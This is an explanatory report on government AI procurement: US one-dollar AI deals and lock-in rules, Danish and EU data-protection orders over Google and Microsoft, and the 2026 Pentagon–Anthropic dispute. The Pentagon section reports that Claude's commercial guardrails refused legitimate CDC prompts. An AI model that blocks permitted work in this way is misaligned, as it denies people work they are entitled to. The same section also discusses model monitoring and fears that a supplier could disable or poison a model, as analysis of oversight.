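The usual remedy for a breach is money, and a one-dollar contract leaves almost nothing to deduct. The supplier mainly fears losing the paid contract that might follow. This gives the agency leverage during the promotional year, because several developers want the same customers, but the leverage fades as the agency comes to need the product. Tillipman therefore advises agencies to secure their terms, and the ability to walk away, before renewal.

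### The health department's renewal

The clearest sign of dependence comes from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. Ten months later, it announced it would award Anthropic a contract without competition, as Alder (2026) reported in *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*. HHS argued that because it required "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

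Tillipman told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She said that the listed tasks are fairly general chatbot services and that the inconvenience of switching does not normally justify skipping competition. Switching was evidently possible, since the same department had already begun moving another tool, the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot Elsa, from Claude to Gemini after the administration ordered agencies earlier in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products.

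HHS did have a reason to hurry. When it published the notice on 19 October, its discounted access was due to end in 12 days and nobody had announced a new price. It described the award as limited and plans a competition to choose several suppliers. The no-bid contract will have been a costly stopgap if that competition takes place soon, but if HHS keeps extending the contract, it will have repeated what happened with the G5.

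### What agencies gained

Agencies can spend a year or more on an ordinary purchase, and AI products change several times in that period. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. A NASA procurement official, Geoffrey Sage, said the deals had been "tremendous" for proving value, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). Delay also harms security. Anthropic says a federal team used its Claude Mythos model to find and fix, in about two days, a flaw that would have let attackers take over a critical system. Human testers had missed it a month earlier. This account comes from the product's supplier, but a slow purchase would have left such a flaw open for longer.

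OneGov also differs from Microsoft's offer in an important way. Microsoft gave away one company's bundle and encouraged agencies to remove the competition, whereas GSA signed several rivals at once. At promotional prices an agency could buy all five products in the table for $3.14 in total and compare them on its own work. Some agencies have used the deals as a starting point for negotiating their own contracts. The choice is still mostly among large developers, though. OneGov's first direct contract with a small business came only in October 2026, as Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*. (That firm has no connection to GSA's USAi platform.)

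Central negotiation gives the government more bargaining power than dozens of agencies negotiating separately, which Stanton considers the main point of OneGov. It can also make it less clear who is responsible. A former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department told FedScoop that his contractor needed a statement of work written for his agency, and that having GSA between the agency and the vendor could make the terms harder to enforce.

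GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and giving roughly 3.5 million employees access, or $400 in savings per employee. The real savings may be smaller. If GSA used commercial prices as its baseline, much of the total is money that agencies would never have spent. Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official who helps run the programme, has said that prices will "eventually increase".

An agency can get most of the benefit with less of the risk by treating the cheap period as a trial. It can use two products side by side, keep its instructions and test questions in its own files, and decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using a product. It should also get the later price in writing before giving the tool to all its staff.

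### The White House rules on lock-in

Rules against vendor lock-in already existed when the first one-dollar deals appeared. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, on 3 April 2025. It directs agencies to include terms in their AI contracts that keep the cost of switching vendors from becoming prohibitive. It covers most federal agencies but exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

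OMB's examples of protection include data and model portability, which means an agency can move its material to another supplier in a usable form. Under a chatbot contract, this would cover files, conversation records and saved instructions, but not the model itself, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not hand over their main commercial models. Knowledge transfer means the departing supplier explains how it set up the system so that a successor can take over. An agency should also have rights to any code or models the supplier produces under the contract.

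OMB asks for transparent pricing and suggests that agencies favour suppliers that avoid minimum spending, exclusive discounts and other arrangements that concentrate purchases on one vendor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 deals avoid minimum spending. The one-dollar offers were transparent about the price for the first year but not about later prices, which are the ones that matter for lock-in.

The strictest limits apply to government data. Contracts must permanently bar the supplier from using non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. The supplier may collect and keep agency information only when it reasonably needs to do so to carry out the contract. Contracts must also let the agency test the system regularly, and the agency should keep its test data from the supplier so that the supplier cannot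 tune its product to the test.

OMB requires contract terms on lock-in "where applicable" but only recommends many of the specific safeguards. For example, agencies "should consider" requiring notice before a supplier adds new AI features. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should immediately settle with the supplier how it will get its data, in what format, and when its access will expire.

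### Signs of compliance

The memorandum's start date excluded the best-known deals, those for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The memorandum applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and GSA announced all three deals before then. It also applies when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract, but a supplier may prolong a promotional price without the agency using such an option.

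There is little public evidence of compliance since then. Agencies had until late December 2025 to update their purchasing procedures, but updated procedures do not show what contracts contain. The 2026 OpenAI deal is a good sign, since it includes usage reporting, a one-year review and GSA's AI terms for protecting government data. The HHS notice is less encouraging. The department's contract may have included portability terms, but if so, they did not make leaving easy enough for HHS to hold a competition in time. The most useful evidence would be a published account from an agency that has moved a whole workforce and its data from one AI supplier to another, including what the move cost.

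### Audits of software licences

GAO's audits of older software show the effects of lock-in when nobody in an agency is responsible for watching for it. In November 2024, GAO reported on restrictive licences, which limit or prevent the use of software in cloud computing. Five of the six agencies it examined said these licences affected the cost of cloud services or their choice of provider.

The restrictions often made agencies pay twice. Four vendors made three agencies buy new licences for software they already owned before they could use it in the cloud, according to FedScoop. Two vendors charged two agencies extra to run the vendors' software on another company's cloud. The Justice Department, NASA and the Social Security Administration reported that a vendor had tried to lock them in.

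GAO gave all six agencies the same two recommendations: to fix their guidance on identifying and reducing the effects of such licences, and to make someone responsible for managing them. All but the Justice Department agreed. GAO's earlier audit, *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), found similar effects on cost and choice at the Defense Department. The audits cover few agencies and do not estimate the total cost to the government.

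As written, the new AI deals avoid one of these traps. OpenAI's discount covers purchases through supported cloud marketplaces, and Anthropic plans to extend its discount to cloud providers within months. An agency could then change its cloud provider without losing its discount on the model. Changing the model would still be harder, and each agency needs a named official who knows what that would cost before the discounts end in December 2028 and January 2029.

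## European data-protection orders over Google and Microsoft services in public bodies

In the European Union, a regulator can force a public body to press its technology suppliers for better data terms, whereas a US agency decides for itself whether to press its AI supplier. Denmark's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, used this power on municipalities whose schools use Google's laptops and online software. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, used it on the European Commission over Microsoft 365. The orders bound only the buyers, but Google and Microsoft changed how they handled the data, and both kept the customer.

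### Why the regulator orders the buyer

A municipality that gives laptops to its pupils is normally the controller of their data, and the supplier is its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the controller to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to sign a contract stating the purpose of the work, the types of data and the people concerned. The processor may act only on documented instructions, must get permission before hiring a subcontractor (a sub-processor), and must allow audits.

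If the supplier also uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller itself, and the public body needs a legal basis for passing the data on, usually in the law that sets its tasks. In *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024), the main decision in the schools case, Datatilsynet stated that neither a supplier's market position nor the use of a standard product excuses a breach.

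The Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, also has a practical reason to start with the buyer. It has full powers over Danish public bodies, whereas the Irish authority leads most cases against Google itself because Google's main European office is in Ireland. A municipality ordered to change how it uses data by a certain date cannot comply alone, so it has to go to the supplier, which must change its service or terms or risk losing the customer.

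### Google in Danish schools

In 2019 a father in Helsingør, a town north of Copenhagen, complained that a school had set up a YouTube account for his child. A boy's name, class and school were visible in a comment on a video, according to DKNYT (2020), a Danish news service for local government. About half of Denmark's municipalities used Chromebooks, laptops built around Google's browser. The laptops had to be configured manually, but most municipalities had handed them out with the default settings.

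Helsingør reported the breach in January 2020. Datatilsynet issued serious criticism in September 2021 and ordered a risk assessment. On 14 July 2022, after finding further breaches, it banned the municipality from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Google Workspace for Education, a package that includes email and shared documents.

DKNYT reported that schools across Denmark were alarmed until Datatilsynet explained that the ban covered only Helsingør. But Datatilsynet (2022) expected municipalities in the same position to act on it. Teachers in Helsingør went back to blackboards, books and paper, according to the law firm Horten. The municipality had already lost tools its teachers used every day, while Google risked losing only that municipality's schools. Datatilsynet confirmed the ban in August but suspended it on 8 September, eight weeks after imposing it, because Helsingør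 had acknowledged the problems and was working with Datatilsynet to solve them.

Datatilsynet replaced the ban with four orders. Helsingør had to amend its contract, map the data flows and show where Google acted as a controller, update its assessment of the risks to pupils, and submit a dated plan for anything it could not fix by 3 November 2022. By late October, Datatilsynet had given the same orders to 52 other municipalities, bringing the total to 53 of Denmark's 98. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, and KOMBIT, a technology company the municipalities own, dealt with Google and the regulator for all of them. KL met the deadline but then twice asked for time to improve its material. The final version arrived on 30 June 2023 with 32 annexes and set out Google's role in each layer of the system.

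| Product | Documents and other content | Data about use |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace for Education | Processor | Controller |
| Chrome Education Upgrade (device management) | Processor | Controller |
| ChromeOS (the laptops' operating system) | Controller | Controller |
| Chrome browser | Controller | Controller |

The municipalities had no contract with Google for ChromeOS or the browser. Google's general terms of service applied instead, as an agreement between Google and the pupils and their parents. The municipalities therefore could not instruct Google about this data, even though the pupils had to use the laptops.

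On 30 January 2024, Datatilsynet accepted that schools could pass pupils' data to Google so that it could run the services, keep them secure and reliable, communicate with the municipalities and meet its legal duties. The regulator rejected what Google called derived purposes: maintaining and improving its products, measuring the performance of ChromeOS and the browser, and developing new features for them.

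KL argued that a municipality needs a legal basis only for sharing data to run the service, and that Google is responsible for what it does with the data afterwards. Datatilsynet replied that a municipality needs a basis for every purpose it knows about when it hands over the data. KL also argued that Danish law requires schools to integrate computers into teaching, and that the tools would become outdated if Google could not improve them. The authority agreed that the tools must develop. But Google offers ChromeOS and Chrome to everyone, so improving them strengthens its general market position, and the data came from children who were obliged to use them. Parliament had not foreseen this when it passed the relevant provisions in 1993.

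Google said that its engineers looked only at overall patterns, such as how often a feature fails in each country, and had no interest in individuals. Datatilsynet accepted that this made the use of data less intrusive, but still found no basis for it in the law on schools.

The municipalities had to explain by 1 March 2024 how they would comply, and to comply by 1 August. Datatilsynet suggested three ways to do so. The municipalities could stop the data flows, which would probably require Google to build a new technical control, get Google to stop using the data for those purposes, or seek a clear law from parliament. Anyone who ignored the order risked a fine or up to six months in prison.

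In June Google agreed with KL to stop using the data for its own derived purposes. The government told the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, that Datatilsynet had accepted on 10 July that the municipalities now complied. Google's agreement came within about five months of the order, but five years after the father complained.

The agreement did not settle what happened at Google's sub-processors outside the EU. On 29 January 2026, Datatilsynet issued serious criticism of 51 municipalities after examining how they had documented the lawfulness of that work. The Danish lawyer Goldschmieding (2026), in *Nyt om persondataret i Danmark*, reports that the authority also gave them two warnings, that they would probably break the law if they did not apply the settings KL had specified, or if they used a processor whose foreign sub-processors could not match European protection. The authority concluded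 that the municipalities could have avoided the whole affair by making the relevant assessments before buying the product.

Settings had been a problem from the start. Graugaard, the father who complained, told parliament that he was still finding faults in the school's system in January 2023.

### Microsoft 365 at the European Commission

The Commission negotiates a licence agreement with Microsoft that other EU institutions also use. The EDPS examined the 2018 version and made 37 recommendations in March 2020. In May 2021 the Commission signed a new version with detailed audit rights and clearer duties for Microsoft as a processor. Five days later the EDPS opened an investigation because it saw signs that several of its most significant concerns remained. In April 2022 it warned the other institutions that it still had concerns about the shared agreement (EDPS, 2022).

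On 8 March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) found that the European Commission had never properly established what Microsoft collected. The contract let Microsoft gather "diagnostic data" from software on users' computers and "service generated data" from its own cloud, but defined both so broadly that they could include almost any personal data. The Commission told investigators that it understood service generated data to be "logs". Its impact assessment recorded that Microsoft would not publish an inventory, because the design was proprietary and disclosure would be a security risk. The Commission's public record of its data processing gave four examples (IP address, time of creation, web address and email address), and an annex listed the events that create the data. The EDPS wanted a list of the types of data, though not of every dataset, because without it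 nobody can check whether a use is lawful or whether sensitive data is involved.

Microsoft also used the data for what the contract called business operations, such as counting how many people used Teams each month. In December 2023 the two sides agreed an amendment that limited this use to non-personal statistics and banned profiling and advertising. Microsoft said the amendment put its existing practice in writing. It said at a hearing that its software scans logs for personal data and either deletes it or replaces it with a code that only the holder of a secret key can match to a person. The EDPS objected that Microsoft kept the underlying records after calculating the statistics. Under European regulators' test, statistics are anonymous only if no individual event can be identified in them and the raw data has been deleted.

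The Commission also broke the rules on transferring personal data abroad. Personal data may leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for a country whose data protection the Commission has formally found adequate. For other countries, the sender normally needs safeguards, often standard contract clauses. Since the EU Court of Justice's Schrems II ruling of 2020, the sender must also check whether local law, for example on surveillance, undermines those safeguards. The Commission had not worked out which data went to which recipients in which countries. Its check of foreign law covered only the United States, although the contract also allowed transfers to other countries.

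The contract also allowed foreign law to stop Microsoft from telling the Commission about a foreign government's request for its data, even if the data was in Europe. Under the EU institutions' rules, only EU or member-state law may forbid such notice.

The EDPS gave the Commission nine months, until 9 December 2024, to stop all data flows to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision, map its transfers, and specify the data types, purposes and instructions in its contract. Missing the deadline could have led to fines. The EDPS also reprimanded the Commission. It rejected Microsoft's proposal that it merely invite the Commission to renegotiate, as well as the Commission's suggestion of an audit. It reasoned that an audit only establishes facts and that it had already tried recommendations in 2020, though the Commission maintained that it had addressed practically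 all of those. Microsoft said publicly that the concerns related largely to stricter rules that apply only to EU institutions, according to TechRadar's *European Commission facing rebuke for using Microsoft 365*.

The Commission filed its compliance report three days before the deadline, and seven months of questions and contract changes followed. On 11 July 2025, the head of the EDPS accepted that the Commission had remedied the breaches (Wiewiórowski, 2025, *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*). That was 16 months after the decision and more than four years after the investigation began.

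The contract now names the data types, the purposes and the countries that may receive data. Microsoft and its sub-processors are bound by instructions. Microsoft may keep a foreign government's request for data secret only if EU or national law requires it or, for data held abroad, if a foreign law that protects people equally well does. Microsoft had also finished its EU Data Boundary, a programme to keep European customers' data in Europe, and was moving more staff and data centres there. The order was not the only reason for this work, since Microsoft had already described parts of the programme at the 2023 hearing.

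The outcome on transfers was less strict than the original order. Data may still go to some listed countries that lack an adequacy decision, under an exemption for important reasons of public interest. The Commission and Microsoft documented that such transfers had been small and occasional since the deadline.

The settlement was still somewhat uncertain in 2026. Some of the measures Wiewiórowski accepted had been scheduled but not yet carried out, and the EDPS did not confirm that the Commission complied with data-protection law as a whole, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025). Transfers to the United States rely on an adequacy decision that the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, but the Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020.

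### What gave the orders weight

In August 2022, Datatilsynet, the Danish data-protection authority, told the municipality of Helsingør that it could not pass on pupils' data to Google for product development. Google did not stop using pupils' data for this purpose until June 2024, when 53 municipalities, more than half of Denmark's total, faced a shared deadline.

Joint negotiation had not been enough on its own. By mid-2023 KL had obtained a full map of the data and a draft amendment that confined Google's use of Workspace data to services the municipalities used. But Google still used pupils' data to improve ChromeOS and the browser, and stopped only after an order named the forbidden purposes and set a deadline. The Commission also gained too little by negotiating. It is one of the most powerful software customers in Europe, but its 2021 renegotiation left the main problems in place.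 Two cases cannot show exactly how much the buyer's size mattered, but in both the supplier made its largest concessions after a large customer received a precise and binding order.

Buyers that act together also share the work of understanding the product. Datatilsynet said the complexity of the Danish arrangements was itself a risk, because a municipality could miss the effect of a small change in the software or the terms. Few towns can employ someone to watch for that. Norway's authority, also called Datatilsynet, inspected 50 municipalities in 2025 and found that schools were using hundreds of digital tools that nobody had assessed well enough. Several of the municipalities asked for stronger coordination.

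### Did dependence blunt the remedy?

The orders can count as a success because they changed how the data was treated, which is the concern of data protection. Google stopped using pupils' activity to develop its products. Wiewiórowski found that the Commission now controlled what happened in its use of Microsoft 365. Neither result forced thousands of people onto a new system, and a regulator has no reason to want a supplier that now follows the rules to lose a customer. The Commission also offered its improved terms to the other EU institutions that use the same agreement, and the Danish government told the Folketinget that the three routes could guide its approach to other suppliers that use public-sector data for their own purposes.

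The strongest evidence on the other side is that the only measure to interrupt a service, the Helsingør ban, lasted eight weeks. After that, both regulators set deadlines that let unlawful processing continue for months. The EDPS noted that the Commission did not need the cloud version of Microsoft's software to do its work, since the EDPS and many other EU bodies managed without it. It also saw possible grounds for tighter limits but judged such limits disproportionate at the time. Neither 2024 decision included a fine.

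Changing supplier would not necessarily have helped the schools. In February 2024 Datatilsynet warned that those planning to move to Microsoft 365 would have to solve a corresponding problem with data passed to the supplier, according to *Denmark's DPA explains system migration concerns following Chromebook case* (2024) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google therefore had less reason to fear that the municipalities would leave.

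The Danish remedy also relies on trusting Google. If the data flow had been cut off technically, a municipality could have confirmed it by checking its laptops' network traffic. But Google still receives data for running the service, and nobody outside the company can easily see what it does with that data. A lawyer writing in the newspaper Kommunen judged that the municipalities had met the order "at least partly".

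Dependence on their suppliers seems to have delayed these buyers more than it weakened the outcome. The orders worked where they named a specific use of data. They were less effective on data transfers, because the supplier's worldwide organisation was harder to change. If municipalities had raised the same points before buying, they could have refused to sign without shutting down their own lessons. It is impossible to know whether Google would have agreed at that stage.

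### What carries over to headsets and AI prompts

Headset telemetry resembles the usage data that caused problems in both cases. A public body can ask its supplier for a version of the Danish table, with a row each for the app, the management service and the headset's operating system, and columns showing who controls each type of data. A regulator can check an entry such as "head position, 60 times a second, deleted when the session ends", but "diagnostics" is too vague. This approach applies whether or not motion counts as biometric data.

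By Datatilsynet's reasoning, a Danish school that required pupils to wear Meta's managed headsets would need a legal basis for letting Meta use the "Service Data" to develop products, and the law on schools probably does not provide one. The EDPS's objection to keeping raw records applies even more strongly to motion data, which can identify the wearer without a name.

AI services have the same split between content, such as prompts and answers, and data about use, such as logs, ratings and abuse reports. A buyer should therefore ask about each separately, starting with whether the supplier trains models on it. Under the US rules described earlier, an agency can permit training by giving explicit consent. A Danish municipality probably could not permit it by consent alone, because the municipality would also need a law that covers improving a product the supplier sells to everyone.

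The contents of prompts are harder to specify in advance than those of usage logs because staff can type anything, including a named child's medical history. The contract can still set the purposes for which the supplier may use prompts, how long it may keep them, and the countries where it and its sub-processors may run the model. The buyer can also tell staff what they must not enter.

Cloud contracts often let suppliers send data abroad in special cases. In an answer published in January 2026, Datatilsynet said that a controller who leaves such a term vague may be accepting the transfers it allows and could face criminal liability, as Goldschmieding reports. Datatilsynet advised public bodies to ask the supplier whether the term counts as an instruction and, if it does not, to forbid the transfers in writing or have the term removed.

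None of this helps when staff use a public chatbot on their own initiative. After many reports of data breaches, Datatilsynet announced on 1 December 2026 that it had tightened its scrutiny of how companies and public bodies unintentionally process personal data in such tools (*Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI*, 2026). If a caseworker pastes a file into a free service, the municipality can still be answerable for the data, but it has no contract to amend or purchase to withhold.

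## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow any lawful military use of its Claude models. When the company refused, the department excluded Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work. The department used its position as a customer to try to remove limits that a supplier had set, whereas Danish municipalities and the European Commission used theirs to tighten the limits on their suppliers.

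### The contract and its two exceptions

Safety guardrails are limits that an AI developer builds into a model or writes into its terms of use to prevent harmful uses. The commercial version of Claude has both kinds, including software that can step in when it detects a harmful request. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had only a monitor that recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not see what the department asked the model to do. It therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual restrictions on military use.

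US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

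Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The concern about reliability is mostly a warning about the product, and better models could resolve it. The objection to surveillance is mostly a judgement about policy, and a supplier would find it harder to argue that such judgements are its to make.

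### From a demand to an exclusion

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract through which the department buys AI. (GSA's draft clause for civilian agencies has a similar phrase, "any lawful Government purpose".)

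Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of obtaining Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

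Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company.

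Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, afterwards wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The department's chief information officer then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to add the ban to current and future contracts with defence companies. The California court dates the order 5 March, and the appeals court in Washington dates it 6 March.

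### Two laws with different definitions

A supply chain risk designation is a formal US finding that a product is too risky to use in government systems, and it bars the product from them. Hegseth's designation of Anthropic relied on two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the newer law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The table compares the laws.

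| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
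| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the Yale legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Neither law is the usual way to stop buying something, and the blog described the 2018 law as rarely used.

### Why one designation failed

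Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She read the 2010 law as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Under that reading, a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term, even if its stubbornness makes the department doubt the company.

The technical case against Anthropic had also weakened by then. Michael's memorandum warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. It has to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the department and its cloud providers test that model before approving it. Michael repeated the shutdown warning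 in a declaration of 17 March but dropped it from his next one, a week later. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It now argued that Anthropic might poison a future version and that the department could no longer trust the company.

Lin also found procedural errors. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available, but the government's records contain no discussion of any. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

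Her most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum included its statements to the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government's other conduct did not suggest that it feared sabotage. Days before he designated Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had threatened to compel it to supply Claude. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using the model. The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

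The government did not defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### Why the other designation survived

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Five months later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the government, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

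The three judges disagreed about what "manipulate" means. The majority used a dictionary meaning of the verb, to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. On the majority's reading, Anthropic controls Claude through training and so can deny the department functions it wants. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). A supplier can therefore be a risk under the 2018 law without any bad intent.

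Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the other verbs in the list. When a list of specific things ends in a general term, courts often limit that term to things of the same kind. A park rule against "cars, lorries and other vehicles" probably does not cover pushchairs. Because sabotage and malicious functions come first, she concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the legislative history also shows that Congress was worried about nefarious actors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

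The wording supports arguments on both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, so it could have required bad intent for "manipulate" and did not. But if "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over how a product works, it applies to every software company and makes "sabotage" nearly redundant.

The judges in both cases knew that Anthropic cannot access an installed model, but they drew different conclusions. Lin reasoned that the department decides when to install a new version, so it has time to test each one and hear the company's side. The majority answered that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and needs new versions, each of which Anthropic shapes. The majority's argument seems stronger over the long run, since an army cannot rely on a 2026 model for ten years, but it does not explain why the danger was too urgent for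 a few weeks' notice.

The majority also allowed Hegseth to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the department's reasons on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June.

The two courts interpreted different definitions, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But they disagreed about the role of Anthropic's speech. Lin found that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, whereas the majority held that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

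### The rehearing request

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases chosen for their similarity are weak evidence, but the split vote and the breadth of the ruling do give the other judges reasons to rehear the case.

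The exclusion remains in force, and the 180 days ran out at the start of September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models. Officials expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On the civilian side, by contrast, GSA renewed its discount on Claude a month after the appeals court accepted that the model was a national security risk in Pentagon systems.

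### The argument for the government

In a democracy, elected officials answer for how the armed forces act. Congress passes laws on war and surveillance, courts interpret them, and voters can remove a president who abuses them, but voters cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company. If a supplier may forbid a lawful use, a private firm is making a decision about national defence that the public entrusted to the government. Any large software company could then do the same for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its investors' politics or its sales in another country.

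Limits that sound narrow can also be hard to apply. The department would need to know when surveillance becomes "mass" and how much human control keeps a weapon from being autonomous, and in a crisis it could not wait for a lawyer's answer. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic had proposed the exceptions as a concession, but a commander could reasonably see them as having to ask a vendor's permission.

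The department also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude's commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic fixed the problem, but it showed that a model's guardrails can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link the question to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and name the contractor as Palantir. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the use, and Anthropic took no action to stop it.

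Ending the July 2025 agreement would not have removed Claude entirely from the Pentagon's work, because contractors had built it into their own products. The government argued that its ordinary powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael's memorandum never gave this as a reason and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. However, those rules generally exempt off-the-shelf products, and a commercial AI model may qualify as one.

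This is a persuasive argument that the Pentagon should not have to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Anthropic agreed, and offered to help with the move to another supplier. The argument is weaker as a reason to label the company a security risk, because the department could have made "all lawful uses" a condition of its next contract and let Anthropic lose to a supplier that accepted it.

Much of what AI makes possible is lawful only because Congress has never considered it, which also weakens the appeal to democracy. The government can answer that Congress should set the missing limits, not a company through its terms of service. But Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum did not go through Congress either. Tillipman objects that making military AI policy by contract lacks public deliberation, and this applies to the Pentagon's preferred terms as much as to Anthropic's.

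### The argument against punishing open terms

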